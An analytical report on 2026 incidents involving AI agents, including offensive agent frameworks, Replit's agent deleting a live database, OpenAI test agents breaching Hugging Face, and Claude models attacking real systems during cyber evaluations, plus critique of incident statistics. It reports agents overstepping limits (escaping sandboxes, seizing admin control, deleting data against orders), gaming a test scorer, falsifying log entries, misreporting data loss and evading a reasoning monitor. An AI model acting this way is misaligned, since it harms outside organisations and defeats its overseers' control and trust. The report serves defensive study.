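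ARTEX, an AI framework for offensive hacking, appeared on GitHub in July 2026. On 25 November Microsoft named four Chinese and two North Korean groups that had used it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*. The magazine also lists an attack that took European Commission systems offline, which the Commission confirmed.

On 30 November, CISA issued an alert about such programs, which it calls agentic offensive frameworks. It had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. The alert is valuable because CISA dealt with these incidents itself and has no security product to sell. But MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* notes that CISA gave no number and named no agency. The alert also has no worked example,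 so readers can't use it to estimate how common the attacks are or check how CISA recognised them.

Most of CISA's advice predates agents. CISA recommends that organisations take systems off the internet where they can, patch the riskiest flaws first, use login methods that resist phishing, limit each account's access and divide their networks. According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), CISA also wants organisations to watch for sudden bursts of activity, because agents currently sacrifice stealth for speed. Ireland's cyber security centre expects agents to blunder into honeypots for the same reason.

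On 1 December Microsoft described a break-in at an unnamed internet provider. Seven minutes after the first activity Microsoft detected, the intruder was querying subscribers' names, addresses and telephone numbers. Within 13 minutes the intruder had placed remote-control programs on three more servers. When a firewall or similar block stopped outgoing connections, the intruder set up a route through another machine.

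Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data in Minutes* gives Microsoft's two reasons for thinking an agent was at work. The first is the detour, which Microsoft thinks nobody could have scripted in advance. This isn't very convincing by itself, because blocked outgoing connections are common and an experienced intruder would have another route in mind. The second, much better reason is that the intruder's traffic went to an address whose domain hosted the control panel of CyberStrikeAI, an open-source program of the same kind as ARTEX. Microsoft concludes that CyberStrikeAI assisted parts of the operation, but says the evidence doesn't establish complete autonomy.

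Microsoft found similar patterns in seven other intrusions on Linux systems, at organisations that included a government body, a retailer and a railway provider. The commands and task names followed similar forms, and the intruders adjusted their methods just as quickly. But Microsoft hasn't confirmed that CyberStrikeAI was involved in any of the seven, or that they belong to one campaign, so its findings don't support counting all eight as agent attacks.

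### More attempts and less waiting

Some campaigns have a count of targets and some count of break-ins. The figures for Storm-0940, one of the Chinese groups using ARTEX, come from IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains*.

| Campaign | Organisations targeted | Known break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | about 30 | "a handful" |
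| Vapor Panda, from 17 October 2026 | more than 200 | 9 |
| Storm-0940's password guessing, 10–14 October 2026 | 8 | 0 |

Storm-0940 tried passwords on 327 accounts and failed more than 151,000 times, at up to 2,900 failures a minute. A simple script could have done the same. In its wider campaign, the group targeted hundreds of organisations and used stolen credentials belonging to an application from ConnectWise, a supplier of business software. Most attempts failed, but the group got into cloud systems at several organisations. The FBI, quoted in The Blaze's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026), counts login attempts against more than 2,250 ConnectWise customer environments.

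Unit 42's account of an operator who ran an agent against more than 460 targets should be read with the same care. That is a lot of targets for a person working by hand, but few for a conventional scanner, so the number alone doesn't show that a model made the difference. To show that, an investigator would have to find attacks that changed from one target to the next in response to what each system returned.

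The amount of stolen data is an even poorer measure of an agent's contribution. Attackers took about 150 gigabytes from Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and January 2026, in a breach also attributed to the use of an agent. But once an intruder has access, a standard command can copy a large database without a model's help. The agent's contribution would be in finding the way in and choosing what to copy. Establishing whether it did either would require comparing the conversations with the model against the agencies' own logs.

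Speed is better documented, but published times often cover only the fastest part of an attack. Kaspersky, another security company, investigated intruders who used CyberStrikeAI against educational institutions. Once installed, the agent secured its access and surveyed the machine within two minutes. A few days later, it spread to other machines, stole passwords and exported a database in less than an hour. But Help Net Security reports that before installing the agent, the attackers had broken in by hand, explored for about a day and then done nothing for two weeks. It then took three to four days to get from installing the agent to controlling the network's administrator accounts.

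There is hardly any evidence of new techniques. CISA states that these programs change neither the methods attackers use nor the flaws they exploit, and Microsoft found no new attack technique in ARTEX. JADEPUFFER relied on a Nacos flaw from 2021 and a default key that had been public since 2020. In a later attack through Marimo, Sysdig saw an agent break out of a container and take over the host machine. Human intruders already knew how to do that, and Sysdig claims only that it had not seen an agent do it before.

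Laboratory results suggest that agents can now link many known attack steps. Microsoft's annual report describes a test in which Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over a simulated company network in 32 steps. Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) notes that the network had no defenders, so the test doesn't show how the models would fare against active defenders.

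Making old methods faster and cheaper to use can still change who gets attacked. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, told Help Net Security that skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, while everyone else faced only routine scanning. He argues that agents make it practical to study a small company's home-made software or a forgotten website, so obscurity no longer protects them. The attacks on Argentine clinics and on African and Latin American schools and universities fit that argument, but criminals attacked such places before they had agents, and nobody has yet shown that these victims would have been left alone without them.

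## Agents that do damage without an attacker

Some agents have deleted data or broken into a stranger's systems while doing a job for their owner. Nobody intended harm in these cases, whereas the intruders who used ARTEX or CyberStrikeAI chose their victims. Unintended damage belongs in a security record because, as OWASP points out, an attacker could use the same permissions. The victim of such a break-in may also be unable to tell it from a deliberate attack until the agent's owner comes forward.

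### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no changes without his approval, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that he couldn't get the data back. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function anyway and recovered the data.

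Lemkin posted the agent's messages on X as events unfolded, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and apologised. The user and the vendor agree on the main facts, so the harm is confirmed, although the data loss was temporary. The agent's own account is much weaker evidence. It wrote that it had panicked, but a model generates explanations of its conduct the same way it generates any other text. It also wrongly said the data could not be recovered, which might have led a user to give up on data that still existed.

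Replit responded by separating development databases from the live ones that customers depend on. This protects data better than Lemkin's order to change nothing, because an agent with no access to the live database can't delete it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attacker using an unknown model, perhaps a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one without any. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

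OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent must exploit a specified software flaw. It had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, to measure everything the models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. Some got past both restrictions and looked for information about the tests at Hugging Face, where they expected to find it. They got into Hugging Face's systems with the help of working keys that its users had left exposed online. The October attacker on LiteLLM had also started from an exposed key, found in a public repository.

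According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to a connected cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed a private repository, but the change never reached a released product.

The known damage was small given how much access the agents had. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later timeline, which lists five customer datasets among the content the agents opened. The datasets' names and files suggested a connection with the tests. The only customer records the agents read were operational data about search queries. Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines, replace keys and bring in outside forensic specialists, so this too is confirmed harm.

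Few agent incidents are this well corroborated. By the time OpenAI found Hugging Face keys among files its agents had stored elsewhere, Hugging Face had discovered the theft and replaced two of the keys. Hugging Face had also recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine they had used. It reconstructed about 17,600 actions and matched them with its own records. The companies could therefore establish, without relying on anything a model had written about itself, that they were investigating the same break-in.

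Hugging Face used language models to sort through the logs. Safeguards in the commercial models it tried first blocked the work, because they treated the attack commands in the logs as a request for help with an attack. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines.

### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents earlier. By 26 May an internal team had seen agents in training exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory, the JFrog program that supplied their software packages. OpenAI took the program offline, patched what it had found and resumed its cyber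 tests on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response. The OpenAI leaders in charge of incidents didn't know then how much the agents were communicating. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it with its own agents until 20 July, while investigating a separate alert.

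Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Hugging Face still had to do the same clean-up as after a deliberate intrusion. Schneier asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the US law against computer fraud, and compares the case with the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that spread across the early internet and led to a conviction.

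### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI invited outsiders to study the agents' behaviour. Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, is based on about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

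METR disagrees with both companies about the motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions, and OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal answers. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce valid answers. But the agents expected the scoring program to disqualify them for not using the intended flaw, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version of the scoring program didn't make that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

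METR's explanation is better supported, because METR could read the reasoning the agents wrote before acting, while Hugging Face had only a record of their actions. Which explanation is right matters for prevention, because locking away the answers would not have removed the agents' reason to attack. Records of earlier test runs were just as useful to them. There is no dispute that the agents had no wish to do damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

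The accounts also differ on whether the agents succeeded in falsifying records of their actions. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found false entries in at least 96 of the records OpenAI had given it, or about 7%. These entries were small, obvious tests, and METR saw no case where an agent had used one to hide something important. Both findings could be correct if OpenAI means a different set of logs, but it isn't clear from either account whether it does.

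METR describes several limits of its investigation. The records were too long for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made errors that took them some time to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR couldn't rule out that the model had misled them deliberately. OpenAI also set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the text. The two organisations agreed on seven questions, one of which METR added at OpenAI's request. METR took no payment apart from about $400,000 worth of free model use. It writes that, apart from the removals marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions.

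Several claims still rest mainly on OpenAI's own account. METR did not examine the warnings before the attack, the agents' later break-in at OpenAI itself, or the company's planned remedies. CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but it was working for OpenAI's side. The account of the missed warnings is believable because it embarrasses the company that wrote it. The claim that OpenAI's customers lost no data favors the company, and nobody outside it has published a check.

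Both companies have revised their statements since July. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that one correction replaced firmer wording about answer keys with a statement about apparent connections. OpenAI later added that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. Articles from the first week may therefore be too definite about what the agents took and may omit the outside accounts they used.

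### The Artifactory flaws that CISA listed

On 2 September CISA added flaws in JFrog's Artifactory and the second LiteLLM flaw to its KEV catalogue. OpenAI's agents had exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory two months earlier. CISA's Artifactory listing plausibly stems from that incident, but the public accounts of it don't prove the connection.

Willison (2026) found that JFrog's release notes for Artifactory 7.161.15 credit OpenAI with reporting eight CVEs. Agents may not have exploited all eight, because OpenAI also used its models to search its infrastructure for flaws after the incident. OpenAI's technical report describes several Artifactory flaws but gives a CVE number for only one, CVE-2026-66384. Agents used that flaw against OpenAI's own systems, but OpenAI says it was not part of the chain of events that led to Hugging Face.

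Finding CVE-2026-66384 in CISA's catalogue would therefore not show that CISA had listed a flaw the agents used to reach Hugging Face. To establish that, OpenAI or JFrog would have to say which CVE number corresponds to which step. A KEV entry also doesn't identify who exploited the flaw, and the actions of an agent that nobody ordered to attack could arguably meet CISA's definition of exploitation. Other companies that run Artifactory need to install the update regardless, because a criminal could use the same flaws.

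### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, Claude broke into real systems belonging to three organisations.

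In the tests, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional company's machines. Irregular, an outside firm, provided the test environment. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude did not have to bypass a barrier to leave the test environment.

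In August, while assembling material for METR, Anthropic found records that its first search had missed, and they contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic describes all four in a later assessment.

| Model | What it reached | Known harm | What it did about signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A company whose web address matched the fictional target's name | Copied credentials and user data, deleted records | Recognised the company as real and continued |
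| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that ran a malicious package it had published, then a security company's database | Took the security company's credentials | Kept describing its surroundings as a simulation |
| Internal research model | One company's internet application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Unauthorised access | Stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside parties' systems | No more severe than the others, on a preliminary assessment | Not yet analysed in depth |

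Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate doesn't measure how likely an agent with an open connection is to attack a stranger. Anthropic counted runs where internet access was possible, and in many of them the model may have found its intended target and had no reason to look further. The search can also miss cases, as the fourth incident shows. Anthropic has since scanned about 481 million records, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious.

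Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could initially reach had not noticed the intrusions, which might have gone undetected without Anthropic's own search. Hugging Face, by contrast, had detected its intruder itself. Disclosure can also take months, as with a June 2026 incident involving an Australian Medicare portal that became public only in September.

The later assessment adds that Opus 4.7 had deleted records, whereas the July post described only the copying of data. It also withdraws most of Anthropic's July excuse that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. Anthropic had based that view on Claude repeatedly writing that the systems it found were part of the exercise, and now thinks it relied too much on what the model wrote.

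Anthropic tested the models' reasoning by restarting them partway through the incidents and changing the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often when the signs that the system was real were clearer, but it generally continued until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often after seeing hints that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model had stopped by itself in the original run but continued in most of the repeats, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. Anthropic concludes that the models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue the task.

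Anthropic made these findings itself and has not named the victims. It has published the full Mythos 5 record, so outsiders can check one of the four cases. It has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, which will initially last eight weeks and include access to staff and to records beyond those of the incidents. This is much broader than METR's work at OpenAI, which lasted six days. According to The Decoder, METR said in July that a full inquiry, including into whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

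### From cyber tests to ordinary work

These tests may have little relevance to a company that uses an agent to answer mail or write software, because the developers had told the models to break into something and had removed safeguards that customers' versions have. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release.

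OpenAI has some evidence for this objection. When it repeated the tests with the standing instructions and surrounding program that customers get in Codex, the tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its former level. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs OpenAI checked. But OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and it already knew what to look for when it ran them, so an unfamiliar failure might be harder to catch.

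A hundredfold reduction also means less when agents influence one another, as these 700 did. More than 90% of those that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began soon joined it. If each agent had decided independently, the same reduction would have left about seven agents attacking. Because they did not, having fewer agents willing to start might have prevented the attack, or one successful agent might still have drawn in most of the rest.

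The early cases at OpenAI are harder to dismiss because they began with ordinary tasks. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to Google Drive files it couldn't open, so it tried to get around its network restrictions to fetch them. Another agent had to set the time on a social media post, found no button for it, and gave itself full control of the machine. Neither was told to hack, and an office assistant will often encounter missing files or buttons.

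Blocked tasks also played a large part in the Hugging Face case. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 make up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the ones that the agents discussed with one another. Agents were also more likely to join in if OpenAI let them work for longer. This suggests that the risk is highest when an agent can't finish its job and has plenty of time to keep trying, though it doesn't show how often customers' agents do damage.

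Anthropic considers its models' behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out an attack, but it reports milder forms of the same recklessness in other settings, including an earlier model's search for users' credentials. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute that deliberately gave it internet access, so the behaviour doesn't require an open connection that nobody knew about.

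Newer models did better in simulated versions of the incidents. In one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their rate may be lower against a real company. It could also be higher if a model can convince itself that a real system is simulated, as Mythos 5 seems to have done.

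The safeguards that Anthropic sells with its models would have caught most of this. The cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. Claude Code's check for automatically approving actions would have blocked two of them. A separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 case because it treated the model's repeated claim to be in a simulation as true.

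## What incident counts show and what they miss

Anthropic had to search its own records twice to find four incidents. People who compile public lists of agent incidents have a harder task, because they can include only what somebody noticed and published. Their totals so depend on who publishes and what the compilers count as an incident, as well as how often agents cause harm.

### How the Agent Incident Registry counts

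*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. The compilers searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, academic papers, court records and the press, then merged 115 duplicates among the 602 candidates they found. They included an event only if they could open a source for it and quote a passage that established what had happened. Another 52 leads failed that test. A quotation proves that somebody made the claim, but the compilers did not check every detail or repeat the attacks.

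A record can cover a single event, a whole campaign or one flaw, so an attack like the one on LiteLLM in March, which took secrets from many companies, counts the same as the deletion of one Replit user's database. The registry has too little information about financial losses to correct for this.

The compilers labelled each record separately for how the event became public, what part the AI played, and whether a real person or organisation suffered a consequence. They class EchoLeak, for example, as a demonstration. Their category of realised harm is close to what earlier sections call confirmed harm.

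| How the event became public | Records | With harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Failure without an adversary | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

Failed attacks on agents usually go unreported, while successful ones may become public because of the damage they cause, so the 84% can't be taken as the success rate for all attacks. The same bias affects reports of failures without an adversary. The Replit agent became widely known because it deleted a database.

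In the five exceptions in the lower rows, research affected outsiders or a flaw had already done damage. In one demonstration, the researchers' code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not agreed to take part. In one disclosure, somebody had used an exposed release token to publish an unauthorised version of a package.

### Why 38% is not a risk

The overall share is an average of the four shares in the table, weighted by the number of records from each route. If researchers published another 200 demonstrations that caused no harm, the registry would have 687 records and still 184 cases of harm. The share would fall from 38% to 27% without any agent becoming safer.

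Kumar and colleagues also report that 81 of the 336 records in which a generative system itself acted, or 24%, involved harm. Of the 151 records they left out, 68% involved harm. They include 44 records of autonomous physical machines, 43 of them with harm, and 36 in which a person acted on a model's output, 31 of them with harm. Presumably many of these events became public only because something had gone wrong.

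A few prolific publishers also have a large effect on the 24%. The largest source is Embrace The Red, the site that published Rehberger's attack on GitHub Copilot. Removing its 75 records, which include none of the 81 cases of harm, raises the share to 31%. Removing the ten largest sources leaves 67 cases of harm in 166 records, or 40%. The remaining publishers are no more representative of agents in use, so the 40% isn't a corrected estimate.

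Calculating a risk means dividing the number of harmful events by the number of agents in use or the number of tasks they performed. The registry has neither of those totals. It doesn't count tasks completed without trouble, or thefts that companies keep quiet. Kumar and colleagues put the statistical uncertainty of the 24% at 20 to 29%, or 15 to 38% if they allow for records that share a source. Both ranges describe only this collection of records, so they can't make up for the missing denominator.

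More autonomy may well increase the risk of harm, but the registry's records can't establish that it does. Among the 336 records, the share with harm is 8% for assistants and 54% for fully autonomous systems. But 33 of the 59 records on fully autonomous systems are attacks in the wild or failures without an adversary, compared with 7 of the 83 on assistants. When Kumar and colleagues gave each level of autonomy in the full registry the same mix of routes, the shares with harm were all between 34% and 45%.

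### Who assigned the labels

One person assigned or settled the first labels. A second reviewer checked all 487 records but could see those labels. People tend to accept an existing answer when they check it, so the review could catch slips but couldn't show whether two people working separately would agree. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this and give no agreement statistic. They marked the AI's role as debatable in 113 records. Depending on how those cases are settled, the share with harm where an agent, generative or not, acted ranges from 27% to 42%.

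The compilers work for a company that sells products for securing agents and so benefits from a long list of incidents. They declare this conflict of interest. They don't seem to have exaggerated in their labeling, since they classified more than half of the registry as disclosures and demonstrations, nearly all of which involved no harm. Their choice of where to search is harder to check, although the data and code that accompany the paper help. They planned a correction process independent of the employer, but it was not yet running when they froze the data.

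The registry is more useful for finding gaps in security tests than for measuring risk. Each of the 1,054 agent tests in InjecAgent hides an attacker's instruction in a tool's reply. The registry lists 92 failures that involved no attacker, including destructive commands and posts that nobody had asked for. An agent could pass every InjecAgent test and still delete a database, as Replit's agent did.

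A much longer list isn't necessarily more complete. The online index *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* has more than 7,000 entries, about 14 times as many as the registry, but it also covers generative AI that isn't part of an agent, and one of its severity levels is merely "info".

### OWASP's votes and its incident data

OWASP used incident data for the first time in the 2026 edition of its Top 10 for applications built on language models. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that practitioners' votes counted for 75% of the ranking and the data for 25%. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, an unofficial analysis by two of the list's leaders (Lambros and Wilson, 2026), describes the calculation.

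Of the 7,714 records collected, 6,639 had enough detail to classify. These are the "real-world incidents" that OWASP mentions when it describes the list. But 6,297 of the 6,639, or 95%, came from databases of software vulnerabilities, which record flaws whether or not anyone was harmed. The other 342 came from AIAAIC, a database of harms and controversies involving AI. Also, 2,394 of the 6,639 don't concern a weakness in a language model. Some are about facial recognition or biased hiring tools.

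The votes also came from few people. OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of experts with contributing to the new edition, but Lambros and Wilson write that about 29 people answered the survey behind the ranking.

To combine the two, Lambros and Wilson put votes and incidents on a common scale, where zero is the average, and calculate

score = 0.75 × votes + 0.25 × incidents.

Votes make up three quarters of a risk's score and incidents make up one quarter. A risk with 2 for votes and −0.5 for incidents would score 1.375, while a risk with 1 for votes and 2 for incidents would score 1.25. The first would rank higher despite its below-average incident record. The data could not measure three of the risks, so their scores depend on votes alone. One of these, unbounded consumption (running up huge computing costs), rose from tenth place to sixth.

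Prompt injection came first in the vote and twelfth among the 20 candidate risks in the incident data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP as accepting in its report that prompt injection would miss the top ten on incidents alone. The estimate of twelfth place is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from fourth to eighteenth. Prompt injection ranks first in the combined list, but a simpler calculation that uses only the order of the risks puts the disclosure of sensitive information ahead of it.

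Lambros and Wilson measure agreement between the two rankings with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They get 0.20, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the rankings may agree moderately or no better than chance.

### How reliable the labels are

Three language models sorted the records, and people checked samples of the results. Two error rates matter here. Precision is the share of records under a label that belong there, and recall is the share of all the records that belong there which the models found. Leaving aside the statistical refinements, the corrected count is

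true number ≈ labelled records × precision ÷ recall.

If 100 records carry a label that has 90% precision and 60% recall, the true number is about 150. For 16 of the 20 categories, nobody had measured recall on the AIAAIC records, so Lambros and Wilson assumed it was about 1%. At that rate, ten correctly labelled records count as roughly 1,000. Misinformation ranked second by incidents and thirteenth in the vote, and its incident count comes largely from AIAAIC records. If it is one of the 16 categories, the assumed recall may explain much of its high incident ranking.

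Lambros and Wilson call the expert ranking "robust" because four "frontier" models did not improve on the classification behind the incident data. That result can't support the description, because the experts' votes never depended on a classifier. Three of the four models had also helped with the original classification, and all four date from 2024 or 2025. The result does suggest that switching to another of these models would hardly change the order of the incident ranking.

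In a smaller comparison, Lambros and Wilson tested their method on 46 agent incidents that another OWASP group had already labelled, and it reproduced only 26% of the labels. This is better evidence that the method sorts agent incidents badly than that it works, though they present it as modest corroboration.

Both leaders work for security companies. Wilson is an executive at Exabeam, and OWASP's *Top 10 List for LLM & GenAI* identifies Lambros as a director at Zenity, the company that attacked the Atlas and Comet browsers. Zenity also supports the project. To their credit, the two leaders published an analysis that makes their own list look less certain.

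### Why prompt injection ranks so low on incidents

OWASP's explanation is that defences keep successful attacks out of the data. Infosecurity Magazine quotes it as "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Lambros and Wilson call the same cause plausible but don't test it. A high count would also have justified ranking prompt injection first, so the explanation needs separate evidence, such as a count of blocked attacks.

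This explanation also fits the data poorly. Vulnerability databases supplied 95% of the records, and a customer's filters don't prevent researchers from reporting a flaw to the vendor, even if they block attacks. Protection built into a product could reduce reports by making flaws harder to find, but Aim Labs, Zenity and LayerX all got through such protection and reported what they had found. Since most records depend on researchers reporting flaws, the low rank also can't owe much to victims who overlook attacks or to attackers who seldom try.

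The way people record and label injections is a better explanation. RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026), a post from Lambros's consulting firm, argues that the incident record undercounts injections because they so often fall outside the CVE system. Each record could also go under only one category, even if the attack fit two. EchoLeak, for example, used an injection to disclose information, and Microsoft's later Copilot flaws have "information disclosure" in their names. Lambros and Wilson found that their classifier put too many records under sensitive information disclosure. When it labeled a record as prompt injection, it was right 93% of the time, so the injections missing from the count are probably under other headings.

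Labelling can't explain why so few victims of prompt injection have been confirmed anywhere, including in the web studies by Google, Forcepoint and Unit 42, but the other explanations remain possible. The invented figures below show how four situations could each produce ten public records of successful injections.

| Situation | Attempts | Succeed | Noticed | Published | Labelled as injection | Public records |
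|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defences | 100,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 20% | 100% | 10 |
| Weak detection | 10,000 | 10% | 5% | 20% | 100% | 10 |
| Poor labelling | 5,000 | 10% | 50% | 20% | 20% | 10 |
| Few attacks | 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 20% | 100% | 10 |

The number of successful attacks is 100 in the first and last rows, 500 where labelling is poor and 1,000 where detection is weak. The public count is the same in every row, so a company can't use it to decide whether to spend more on filters, monitoring or something else.

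Some evidence suggests that attacks are few. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found attackers preferred phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers to elaborate attacks on models. But that research dates from 2023 and 2024, before most companies had agents worth attacking, and an attack on an agent can be as simple as hiding a sentence in an email.

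Weak detection is also a plausible explanation. RockCyber notes that a model following a poisoned instruction produces a fluent answer and no error, which monitoring software registers as normal operation. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into had not noticed the intrusions, although these were not injection attacks. The number of injections that go unnoticed is unknown, and defenders' success rate is just as poorly documented.

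Other data could separate the explanations:

- Decoy assistants with real-looking mailboxes and no filters would show how many attempts arrive. If hardly any did, strong defences could not be the reason for the low count.
- A company could send harmless test instructions to its own agents and record how many the filters stop and how many of the rest its staff notice.
- Investigators could take known data leaks and trace each one back through the agent's logs, to see how many began with hidden text that nobody had suspected.
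- Two people could label the same sample separately, with permission to give a record several labels.

OWASP could start with the last of these, because it already has the records. The logs are harder to get, since only the companies that run the agents have them.

### Advisory counts and surveys

OWASP's June 2026 report on agents also counts the security advisories that each project has published. According to Help Net Security, the workflow platform n8n has the most, with 57, followed by Claude Code with 22, AutoGPT with 15, Dify with 13 and Roo-Code with 11.

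The 57 advisories for n8n could mean that its code has more flaws than Claude Code's, but n8n may have more researchers looking at it or maintainers who publish more readily. A project that fixes all its flaws without publishing advisories has a count of zero. The count also doesn't measure how many flaws attackers exploited. Langflow isn't among the five, although CISA had listed six exploited flaws in it by September. It may not have been one of the 53 projects that OWASP tracked.

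The five totals don't support Help Net Security's view that coding agents are at the centre of the problem very well. Claude Code and Roo-Code, the two coding agents among the five, account for 33 of the 118 advisories (28%), while coding agents make up 28 of the 53 tracked projects (53%). A customer comparing two products would learn more from how quickly each vendor fixes reported flaws and whether attackers have used any of them.

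Surveys count organisations instead of events, and their results depend even more on wording. If 88% of organisations report a "confirmed or suspected" agent incident, 80% might have only a suspicion and 8% a confirmed case, or the reverse. The incidents could range from a stolen customer database to an agent emailing the wrong colleague. Without the questionnaire, the sample and the split between confirmed and suspected cases, the figure is no evidence of how many organisations suffered harm.

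Respondents may not know the answer either. According to IBM data cited in OWASP's report, only 37% of organisations have a policy for detecting AI tools that staff use without approval. An organisation with no way to find its agents can't reliably confirm or rule out an incident.

### What a report on an agent incident should record

Better counts depend on better reports of individual incidents. In September 2026, Pustozerova and colleagues proposed what such a report should contain, drawing on 23 experts from universities and industry. Existing forms for AI incidents suit a system that takes one input and produces one output. An agent may read a document, save a note, call a tool and pass a job to another agent before anything goes wrong, so a form with room only for the last step would leave out the cause.

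The proposed fields fall into three groups:

| Part of the incident | What to record |
|---|---|
| The agent's course of action | Messages, reasoning text, where outside data came from, everything read and written, the autonomy allowed and the autonomy used |
| What the agent could do | Tools available and tools used, with inputs and replies; effects on the operating system; trust boundaries; the agent's identity, its login tokens and who delegated the task |
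| Other agents involved | The planned arrangement of agents, those that took part, the protocols they used and the messages they exchanged |

Several fields distinguish what the design allowed an agent to do from what it did. If an agent had permission to send mail but leaked a file by loading an image, a list of its permissions would wrongly point investigators to the mail tool, while a record of its calls would show the leak. A record of where outside data came from would let investigators trace a harmful note in an agent's poisoned memory to a page it had read months before. For the malicious file in the Downloads folder, a record of what the agent read would identify the file but not show how it got there.

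A model can misdescribe its own situation in its reasoning, as Claude Mythos 5 did. A report should give the agent's reasoning alongside its tool calls and, where possible, the victim's records, so that readers can check the reasoning against them.

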